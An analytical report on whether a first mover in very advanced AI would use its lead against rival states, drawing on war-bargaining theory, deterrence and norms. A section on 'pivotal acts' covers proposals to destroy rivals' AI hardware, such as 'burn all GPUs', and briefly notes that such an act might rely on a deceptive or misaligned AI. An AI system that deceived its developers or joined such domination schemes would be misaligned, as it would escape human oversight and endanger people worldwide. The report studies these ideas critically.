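# Would the first to build very advanced AI use its lead against rivals, and how would governments decide?

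## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Some are also aiming for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all such tasks. These systems could speed up weapons research, cyber operations and economic growth, so some strategists expect the first mover, or leader, to gain a large, perhaps overwhelming advantage. The leader is the state or company that first has AI able to transform military or economic power. This report asks whether the leader would use its advantage against rivals, and how the governments involved would decide. Most writing on this concerns the United States and China, but the logic applies to any pair of rivals, as Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

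Suppose a government learns that a company in its country has AI that could outmatch every rival's cyber defences and weapons research, and its advisers expect the lead to last perhaps a year. No rival has attacked or threatened to. Some rivals have nuclear weapons. The government could share the technology, profit from it, use it to pressure its rivals or use it to attack them. It could also choose to do nothing until the lead is gone.

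The question has three parts: whether the leader could prevail in such a case, whether it would want to, and whether its government could decide to, when a president, a legislature, generals and a private company may each control part of the decision. A leader might be able to win but see no benefit in winning, or its president might want to act but fail to get the others to agree. Even the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* framed much of this debate, gave reasons why a human organisation might not use such an advantage.

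Whether the leader could prevail is more than one question. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz asks whether any AI could in principle let a superpower dominate the world, and then whether the United States could build it under present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment. Mateusz complains that advocates of racing to build it usually assume the answer to both is yes. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that owning AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail.

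### What a leader could do to its rivals

"Using the advantage" covers very different acts. From mild to extreme, they run roughly as follows:

1. The leader withholds technology. It refuses to sell rivals its best models, or the chips they would need to build their own.
2. It sabotages rival AI projects, by hacking them, damaging their data centres or, at the far end, bombing them.
3. It coerces. It demands that a rival give up an AI programme, a weapon or a territorial claim, and threatens harm if the rival refuses.
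4. It launches a disarming first strike, an attack whose purpose is to destroy or disable the rival's means of retaliation.
5. It conquers the rival, or removes the rival's government and installs another.

Sabotage alone can mean many different acts. Delaney ranks those that a trailing country might use to stall the leader, most of which a leader could also use against a trailing country. The ranking starts with cyberattacks on data centres and training runs, then rises through covert damage to cables and grid connections, the assassination of researchers, and missile strikes to nuclear detonations. Delaney regards cyberattacks as already normal between states, and physical strikes on another country's civilian AI projects as far outside current norms.

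The leader can also coerce rivals with threats instead of force. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the belief that whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to neutralise all opponents easily. On that view, the leader could use threats or military action to shut down every other AI programme in the world, making its lead permanent.

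*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines trampling as using an AI lead to threaten another state's survival, and restraint as choosing not to do so, even when it would be easy. Conquest is plainly trampling, and an export ban on its own is not. Coercion may or may not be trampling, depending on what the leading state demands. A leading state could therefore show restraint in this sense while cutting off a rival's supply of chips and hacking its data centres. Anyone who predicts that the leading state "would act" or "would hold back" needs to say which acts they mean.

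The leader could also outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. RAND, a US research organisation, calls this a decisive economic advantage. Better AI, wider use of it and reinvestment reinforce one another until the followers can no longer catch up. No government has to choose war, but a rival could still end up about as weak as if it had lost one.

### How large the lead must be

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for what the first to build very advanced AI could gain. Mateusz quotes the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages" large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination".

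Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an overwhelming one by how much the state would lose in using it. A state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing to get what it wants from any adversary. With an overwhelming advantage, it also gets this with negligible losses. For example, a leading state might be certain to defeat a nuclear-armed rival but not certain of stopping the last three missiles. Its advantage may be decisive, but it is not overwhelming, because it could lose three cities. Delaney also mentions less dramatic losses, such as lost trade and resources diverted from an economy that AI is making grow very fast.

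Other writers use the words differently. Amadori and colleagues describe a decisive advantage as the ability to neutralise adversaries "with little or no cost to itself", which is what Delaney calls overwhelming. Patell and Guest require that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a leader's weapons and still disagree about whether it has a decisive strategic advantage. How much the leader would lose in winning matters most for whether it would want to act. If victory is certain but would bring heavy losses, the leader has a strong selfish reason to leave rivals alone. That reason mostly disappears when the expected losses are close to zero, and restraint then depends on the leader's values.

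A state can also be far stronger than its rivals and have neither. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was much more powerful than its opponents and, in Mateusz's judgement, failed completely. These cases are decent evidence about conquest but weaker evidence about the rest of the scale, since US forces toppled the governments in Kabul and Baghdad within months and the failure came later. A leader that only wanted to wreck a rival's data centres would not have to govern anybody.

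No particular level of AI makes an advantage decisive. Delaney stresses that reaching superintelligence a week early would not by itself bring supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap between the two sides. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the example of a leader at capability level 30, which might gain very little if its competitor is at level 29 but might gain everything if the competitor is at level 15.

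Two processes affect the size of that gap. An intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI does the work of improving AI, could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Diffusion, the spread of a technology to rivals by imitation, purchase or theft, could shrink the lead. *Against racing to AGI* notes that a huge lead becomes unlikely if rivals can steal the leader's model and have the skill to use and improve it.

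### Retaliation, and the timing of an attack

Any plan to dominate a nuclear-armed state must deal with its second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that would survive an attack and could retaliate. States protect these forces by putting missiles on submarines, moving them around on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued in an 80,000 Hours interview that nuclear deterrence does much to stop states with far better technology from imposing their political will on weaker ones. Patell and Guest make the same point about AI, arguing that an advantage is decisive only if the leader can reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it would accept. A disarming first strike is the direct way to attempt that.

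A state makes a preventive attack because it expects its rival to be more dangerous later, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to strike. Bombing a half-built reactor is preventive, whereas hitting bombers while crews load them for a raid is pre-emptive. Almost every attack discussed in connection with an AI lead is preventive, whether the leader strikes before others catch up or a rival strikes before the leader pulls away. Writers on the subject are careless with these terms and call preventive attacks pre-emptive. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, imagines a country with AGI attacking "preemptively" before its rivals get AGI, and Mateusz writes of a "pre-emptive" Chinese strike to keep the United States from getting it.

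Preventive wars can start even when both sides would be better off with a deal, because one side will later have reason to break it. This is called a commitment problem. The leader in the opening case could promise today to leave its rivals alone, but the rivals would have to judge whether it will keep that promise in a year, when it is far stronger and they have little left to punish it with.

### Who the first mover might be

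In the United States, the first mover would probably be a company. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while US private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024. The leading labs also understand their systems better than the officials who regulate them do, so a breakthrough could surprise the government. The opening case assumes that the government finds out about the breakthrough, but it might not, or not right away.

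A state could also be the first mover, by building the system itself or by taking over a company that has. Or a company could build the system and run it under state direction. The difference matters because a company acting alone can reach only part of the scale. It can refuse to sell, and it might be able to sabotage a competitor's computers, but it has no missiles or army. Segal allows that superintelligence could let a lab develop its own weapons. Short of that, the worst acts need a government, and the company's cooperation then matters a great deal. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk even while the company's Claude model was supporting US military operations in Iran.

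Patell and Guest still think it reasonable to treat an American company's lead as America's. The government can buy what the companies make, and it has already given four of them awards worth up to $200 million for military AI. Its ties to them may also grow closer as the stakes rise. Rivals may assume close ties even where none exist. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's ability as an extension of US state power. Such a belief matters as much as the truth when a rival is deciding whether to strike. Delaney, who models each country as a single decision-maker, concedes that this fits China better than the United States. China has a policy of military-civil fusion, which speeds the transfer of technology such as AI from civilian firms to its armed forces.

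### The gap between the United States and China in late 2026

US companies have the strongest models, and the best Chinese ones are between four and nine months behind, depending on who measures and what they test. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, gives scores from the current index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each score 62, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts the gap at only 11 to 12 points, which does not fit those scores, so the exact gap is uncertain.

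The choice of test greatly affects the results. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world until Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. Earlier that month, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A percentage gap can look small because the test has become too easy for the best models. 祁 suspects that the older tests failed to show a real difference.

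Months are the more useful unit here, because a lead gives its holder time to act. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. The gap was smaller in hacking skill. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, relays a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. Chris McGuire, interviewed in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), took that to mean a gap of about six months in cyber and put China six to eight months behind overall. By late November,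 Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was warning of a gap of up to nine months.

The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The one-year lead in the opening case would be longer than average but within that range.

The gap in computing capacity is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. In 2026, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick. That is 7% of the capacity of the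 world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China stays within months of the United States on much less hardware partly through efficient engineering and diffusion. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. McGuire also describes distillation, in which a company sends up to millions of queries to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The White House says Moonshot did this for Kimi K3 and trained the model on banned US chips in Thailand. If so, part of China's position depends on channels that the United States is trying to close.

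All these comparisons between models cover only those that companies have released or announced. They would not include a system like the one in the opening case, which is still inside the company that built it.

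## The case that the leader would act against its rivals

The best-known argument that a leader could overpower everyone else comes from *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects superintelligence to amount to billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human, working day and night. If they developed weapons, they might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress.

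Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a gap of that size can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's edge came from well-understood technology: guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

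But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is poor evidence about an attack on China or Russia. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader's advantage would be decisive even against them. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border undetected and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He cites as an early example Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99% of which the defenders shot down. But if those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% would have meant three nuclear explosions, so a leader would need a much better defense.

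He adds that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. The first superintelligent systems might hack and shut down other countries' armed forces before anyone had built new weapons. On this argument, today's US lead over China could become decisive without growing, as long as it still exists when the explosion starts.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal, rather than conquer them, once it is clear that the United States will win. They would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology, and in return they would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody will interfere in their affairs. He expects them to accept because they will have no other option, so the deal would still be coercive. Amadori and colleagues find the same hope among other believers in the dominance doctrine, some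 of whom want a coalition of democracies to use diplomacy to press all other countries into such a regime. Aschenbrenner is less hopeful about a close race, in which he thinks the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", at least initially.

### Why a leader would want to dominate

A state that can win still needs a reason to attack. Realists, one of the main schools of international relations, offer one that does not require the leader to be greedy. James Fearon summarizes the standard argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995): states have no world government to punish an attacker, cannot see each other's motives, and know that motives can change, so they become suspicious and arm themselves.

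Realists disagree about how much power is enough. Defensive realists think states mostly want security and should be wary of seeking more power, because others will unite against them. Offensive realists, most famously John Mearsheimer, think a state is safe only when nobody is strong enough to threaten it, and so will seize dominance whenever it can do so without unacceptable losses. Great powers rarely can, since their rivals arm, form alliances and keep nuclear weapons. A decisive AI lead could overcome all of these obstacles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a state with such an advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". A government that has lived under the threat of nuclear attack for decades might well regard ending that threat as self-defence.

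Even defensive realism, the milder version of the theory, can imply that the leader would act against its rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that people who want the United States to race usually argue as defensive realists. They say the country must build superintelligence first so that no adversary can use it against Americans, and they deny wanting to expand American power. But winning the race would not remove the fear that justifies it. If a Chinese superintelligence would be an intolerable threat this year, it might still be one next year, when China catches up. A leader that raced out of fear would then have much the same reason to stop whoever is in second place.

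The leader could also try to protect itself without attacking, for example by using its lead to build the missile defences that Aschenbrenner describes. That is a serious alternative, but a rival with its own superintelligence might later find a way through those defences. The leader's safety would then depend on how long it stays ahead.

### The closing window

Fearon asks why states fight at all, since war destroys lives and wealth and there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer. If a war would probably leave one state with most of a disputed territory, the two could agree on a similar split and keep everything the war would have destroyed. One reason they sometimes fail to agree is the commitment problem. In Fearon's version, this problem arises even though each government knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants, and both would like to avoid the costs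 of war.

Applied to an AI leader whose rivals are catching up, the argument goes like this:

1. The leader is stronger now than it will be later.
2. If it fights now, it will probably win, and can then keep most of what the two sides are competing for.
3. To prevent the war, the rival has to offer the leader at least as much as it expects to get by fighting.
4. The rival can concede a great deal today. It can also promise to go on conceding after it has caught up.
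5. Nobody can enforce that promise, and the rival will have every reason to break it once it is strong enough to demand better terms.
6. The leader therefore counts only today's concessions and whatever the rival would still give up later. If these are worth less than fighting now, it attacks.

Powell (2006) turned this into a general condition. Call the rising side 1 and the declining side 2. *M*₁ and *M*₂ are what each could secure for itself by fighting, *B* is the value of everything there is to divide, now and in future, and δ is a discount for the fact that later gains count for less. Peace breaks down when

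δ*M*₁(next period) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)].

The danger of war depends on how fast power is shifting compared with the surplus from bargaining, which is roughly what a war would destroy. A fast shift is dangerous when war would destroy little, and AI might both shift power quickly and make war less destructive.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader and a rival compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The leader would win a war now with probability 0.9, but this falls to 0.5 once the rival has caught up. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the winner gets the prize in that period and any later one. If the leader fights now, it can expect 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7.

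To avoid a fight, the rival can offer the leader the entire prize in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period the rival could get 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 by fighting, so it will not accept less, and the leader can keep at most 0.6. The best peaceful deal is therefore worth 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 to the leader, which is less than it expects from fighting, so it fights.

The rival expects only 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1 from the war. Both would do better if they agreed that the leader would take the whole prize now and 0.8 of it later, which would give the leader 1.8 and the rival 0.2. But in the second period, the rival could get 0.4 by fighting instead of the 0.2 it had agreed to. The leader knows this in advance, so it can't rely on the rival to keep the deal.

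Small changes to the numbers reverse the outcome:

| | Rival catches up, war is cheap | Rival catches up, leader suffers retaliation | Rival never catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's cost of war | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Leader's chance of winning now / later | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Value of fighting now | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Value of the best peaceful deal | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Outcome | War | A deal exists | A deal exists |

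If some of the rival's nuclear weapons survive and raise the leader's losses from fighting to 0.3, fighting is worth only 1.5 and a deal exists. The threshold between fighting and a deal is a loss of 0.2. A leader whose lead is permanent does not fight either, because it can get the whole prize in both periods by demanding it. Peace in this model can be very harsh for the rival, which may have to give up everything in the first period to avoid being attacked, even when it can retaliate.

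The leader could have reason to act against its rivals even if it did not fear an invasion. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. He gives the example of Kuwait. If Iraq had then conquered Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over the price of oil. The leader in AI might likewise worry about the terms it would get on Taiwan or trade once China had caught up.

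Even if two states cannot share world leadership, Powell shows that this alone would not make them fight. Both would be better off drawing lots for it than going to war, with the same odds and none of the damage. The problem is again that nobody could make the loser accept the result.

The argument has some historical support. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing strength. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later. However, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so Fearon concludes that fear of the future made them much more willing to risk a war but did not cause it by itself.

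AI could also create another commitment problem by rewarding whoever strikes first. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to shoot. Expecting to deal with each other again does not help, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Between states, no peaceful settlement can hold if striking first instead of second improves a side's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon doubts that this has ever caused a war on its own. Even in 1914, when leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. An AI that could disable an enemy's forces in an afternoon might be a clearer case of this problem than any he considered.

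### Whether the window would really be closing

The closing-window argument is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state should avoid war, because it will get stronger by waiting. A leader whose lead is growing through an intelligence explosion is a rising state, so it has no closing window, but its rivals do and might be the ones to attack.

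The two arguments are compatible when the lead is large enough to win with and the leader expects to lose it. It might expect to lose the lead if spies are about to steal the model, or if a rival with more electricity and factories is about to start its own intelligence explosion. Both situations are plausible, but they support a much narrower claim than "whoever gets there first will attack". The prediction about rising states also has exceptions. Monteiro and Debs point to Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak and rising states that went to war anyway.

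It is also unclear what the war would achieve. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the standard account does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The example above has the same gap, because it assumes that the winner keeps the prize. A leader that bombed a rival's data centres would leave the rival's engineers and their knowledge in place, and the rival could start again. The leader would have to keep bombing, or control the country closely enough to prevent a second attempt. A limited attack might therefore only delay the rival, and a lasting solution might require something close to conquest.

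Fearon also writes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its own new strength. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. A trailing AI power could, for instance, offer to cap its computing capacity, if the leader had a way to check. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post by an unnamed writer on the forum LessWrong, is less optimistic. It applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of war.

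### Attacking to prevent a catastrophe

Some people think the leader should stop even friendly rivals. They worry that a rival will build an AI that nobody can control. A promise of good behaviour does not help much with that, because a rival could make the promise sincerely and still make a mistake.

They call the solution a "pivotal act". *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, defines it as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, this means an action that decisively improves humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI. Curing cancer would not qualify, but using a limited AI to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising would. Arbital adds that, in the best case, the prevention would be temporary and cause only acceptable collateral damage. Some candidates hurt nobody, such as making people much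 more intelligent. But the best-known example, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) reports hearing the argument for such an attack from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were not joking. The argument has three steps. AGI could cause human extinction if its developers do not align it very carefully with human values. If the first group to build safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build unsafe AGI eventually. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

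Critch accepts the first two steps, though he says the world, not the first group, would be letting the others continue. He rejects the conclusion. He argues that a company planning to attack all its competitors would have to hire people who are comfortable with that, and they would have trouble trusting outsiders and eventually each other. As staff left, news of the plan would spread. Competitors would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, so they would race harder and take more risks. If the company did build very advanced AI first, it would be under pressure to act before anyone could stop it, using a system that might be deceptive or misaligned.

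Critch proposes that companies show outsiders what their systems can do well before AGI arrives, so that governments have evidence to regulate on. He thinks humanity should develop a way to shut down runaway AI by force, such as devices that disable hardware with an electromagnetic pulse, but that AGI companies should not plan it. In a June 2022 follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines many states and companies each building part of such a system.

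Defenders of pivotal acts replied that this depends on cooperation they no longer expect. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," one commenter wrote under the first post. Yudkowsky asked who would run Critch's network of pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these plans are, and that Critch's sounded milder only because it was vague. Another commenter, who expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years if nobody stopped it, argued that a careful developer would already be slower than its careless competitors and could not wait for a committee.

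Most of this disagreement comes from different guesses about how dangerous the second and third AGIs would be and how much help the first developer could get from governments. If one careless project is enough to kill everyone and no government will listen, the case for force is hard to dismiss. That case is much weaker if the first safe AI can protect people in other ways. A commenter on Critch's first post suggested that such an AI could help develop vaccines, deter attackers and help rivals reach agreements.

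In 2022, little suggested that companies would act on the argument. Critch wrote that year that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to believe in it. A government might accept it more readily. Aschenbrenner already wants the United States to use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", as he says it did with nuclear weapons, where American military power ultimately backed the rules. A president who feared both China and rogue AI would have two reasons to act against rivals, and could present an attack as a service to humanity.

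### What has to be true for the leader to act

For the leader to act against its rivals, its lead has to be large when it decides. Katzke and Futerman argue that this requires a very rapid or sudden leap in military capability. If AI improves armies gradually, other states can make the same improvements and stay roughly level. If rivals can see early that a project will lead to dominance, they can interfere before it is finished. The leader also has to recognize its advantage. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. They also note that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, so a government could easily misjudge how far ahead it is.

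The leader would fight only if it could bear any retaliation. In the numerical example, raising its cost of war from 0.1 to 0.3 made peace possible, and losing several cities would presumably be worse than that. Fearon's theory supports much of the case that the leader would fight, but he is doubtful on this point. Rendall and colleagues report that he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might take the risk if a rival were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

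Finally, someone has to be able to decide to attack. Fearon assumes throughout that each state is a single rational actor, a "billiard ball", and the example above likewise has one player who knows the odds, bears the losses and gives the order. In a real country, several people and institutions share the decision, and their disagreement could easily prevent an attack that would make sense for a single decision-maker, though it would not always do so. Powell also describes how factions inside a country can fail to agree on how to divide things at home, because none of them can commit to the division, and end up in a war abroad.

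## The case that the leader would hold back

### What conquest would add

A leader that is getting rich very quickly from AI may have little to gain from conquering its rivals, so it could leave them alone out of self-interest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its economy grows by 30% a year and a rival's economy is two-thirds as large. Annexing the rival overnight, intact and for free, would make the leader's economy 1.67 times as large, while two years of growth at home would make it 1.69 times as large. A war that stalled growth for two years would therefore leave the winner slightly poorer than if it had stayed at home, even if the conquered economy then grew as fast as its own. At 3% growth, the leader would need about 17 years to match the gain from annexation, so conquest would be much more tempting.

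Winning a war would probably also hurt the leader, even one with what Delaney calls a decisive advantage. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that opponents in a war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist loses a good part of the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a clever deception, but also on luck. If French and British generals had sent forces to the Ardennes sooner, they could have encircled the attackers. An AGI might have found the best available gamble, but that gamble could still have failed.

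Weisiger also expects every new weapon to provoke a countermeasure. In Ukraine, both sides counter drones with jamming and plain netting. An army that relied on AGI would keep losing equipment, and could fight only as fast as its factories replaced it. Then it would have to govern the people it had beaten. If they suspected that any message favouring the occupier was AI propaganda, they might resist more.

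Weisiger is writing about AGI, though, while Aschenbrenner's leader has superintelligence, decades' worth of extra weapons research and factories run by robots, so it could replace its losses easily. Weisiger also accepts that an army unprepared for modern battle should not fight a conventional war against an elite one, as Iraq's did. If the leader's advantage is that large, the argument about occupation is stronger than the argument about the battlefield.

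A rough calculation shows how much depends on the leader's motive. Score its peaceful future at 100, and suppose it would certainly win a war. The rival's resources add 2, because a state this rich already has most of what it wants. The war uses up 1 in diverted effort and lost trade. With probability *r*, some of the rival's weapons get through and do 50 points of damage. Attacking is then worth

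2 − 1 − 50*r*,

which is positive only if *r* is below 2%. The leader would have to be more than 98% sure that nothing would get through, all for a gain of at most one point in a hundred.

But the leader may be frightened, not greedy. Let *q* be the probability that the rival, if left alone, later catches up and does 50 points of damage itself. If a war would end that danger for good, attacking is worth

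2 − 1 + 50*q* − 50*r*,

and the leader gains by attacking whenever *r* is less than *q* plus 2%. If it sees a 10% chance of disaster in leaving the rival alone, it should accept a risk of retaliation of up to 12%. The cost argument is therefore strong against greed and much weaker against fear, and the people who want the United States to race mostly argue from fear.

However, missile defences and an agreement might reduce *q* without a war. If they could cut it from 10% to 1%, the leader would again have to be about 97% sure of escaping retaliation before an attack made sense. The calculation also applies only to the most violent options. Hacking a rival's data centres takes few resources and is far less risky than conquest, so a leader might reject war on these grounds and still sabotage everyone else's AI projects.

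### What a leader gains from others' consent

A leader can buy much of what it might otherwise take by force. Its AI industry probably depends on other countries for supplies, at least at first. American companies rely on chips from Taiwanese factories, which use Dutch machines, and China refines most of the world's rare earth metals. A war could cut off these supplies just when they were most valuable.

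In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that a state that comes out of a major war far stronger than the others can dominate them, abandon them, or join them in institutions that bind it too, and that the last option is often the best. Weaker states fear being dominated or abandoned, so the strong state accepts limits on how it uses its power, and in return they accept its leadership. It then needs to coerce them less. Institutions are also hard to undo, so the arrangement can outlast the power that made it possible. Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and finds this pattern most clearly after 1945, when the United States tied itself to its allies through NATO and new economic institutions. He thinks democracies can make such bargains more easily, because outsiders can watch how they reach decisions and try to influence them.

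Ikenberry's argument, like the closing-window argument, starts with a leader that fears its advantage may not last. Instead of fighting while it can still win, as Fearon's declining state may do, this leader uses its strongest years to set up rules that will favour it after the others have caught up. For an AI leader, that might mean inspections, limits on the most dangerous systems and a guaranteed share of the benefits for everyone. Whether this is better than fighting depends on how hard it would be for a stronger rival to break the rules.

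The bargain also depends on the leader needing something from the others. An AI leader with a permanent lead, whose machines did most of its work, might not need their labour, markets or goodwill. Delaney notes that once a state has a decisive advantage, the normal forms of international pressure no longer apply to it. So Ikenberry's argument gets weaker as the lead becomes larger and more lasting, and an attack would harm the leader least when its lead is overwhelming.

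American restraint was also more limited than it sounds. The United States held back mainly in its dealings with allies and former enemies, while the Soviet Union stayed outside the arrangement and faced American weapons. *Wagering on a Progressive Versus Liberal Theory of National Security* describes the traditional US approach as a package of military superiority, alliances, trade and institutions, in which the institutions serve "to legitimate and sustain the entire enterprise". A leader could follow this example by sharing its AI with allies and using it to threaten everyone else.

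### Norms and voters

Some leaders might think an attack is wrong, even if it would benefit their country. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American presidents have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945 partly because they and the public came to see it as unacceptable. The United States fought long wars in Korea and Vietnam without using them, although neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had any. Both had powerful allies, so caution may explain part of this restraint, but the cases suggest that a norm can restrain a state that has plenty of weapons.

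Public opinion may support that norm only weakly. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans to imagine a war in which a ground invasion of Iran would kill 20,000 US soldiers. Nearly 60% said they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city instead, even if it killed two million civilians. The taboo also covers only nuclear weapons. An AI leader might hope to disable a rival's forces with drones and hacking while killing few people, and there is no comparable taboo against that.

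A norm against preventive war would be more relevant, since most attacks by an AI leader would be preventive. Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that only non-democracies fight preventive wars against rising great powers. He found that declining democracies try to accommodate rising democracies and form defensive alliances against rising autocracies. If Schweller is right, the United States would respond to China's progress in AI by gathering allies, not by attacking.

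Jack Levy disputed the general claim about democracies in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008). Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, both largely to stop a future threat. Defenders of Schweller can reply that Iraq was not a great power, and that democracies are more careful with opponents who can hurt them. That is probably true, but a large enough AI lead would make China as weak compared with the United States as Iraq was in 2003, and then the Iraqi cases would be the better guide.

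The norm against preventive war can also weaken. Scott Silverstone's *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) finds that American politicians and citizens in the early Cold War regarded preventive war as plain aggression, and that this helped stop the United States from attacking the Soviet Union while it still had the advantage. By the 1990s, the Clinton administration was considering a preventive strike on North Korea, and Silverstone finds no trace of the old norm in the decision to invade Iraq. *Making economic policy as if democracy matters*, by the writer Ryan Avent, says the invasion itself further weakened the norm against wars of aggression and undercut American credibility. That damage lasted long after the battlefield victory, which supports the argument that a leader would hold back to avoid harming itself. But the norm may also be weaker the next time a president wants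 to break it.

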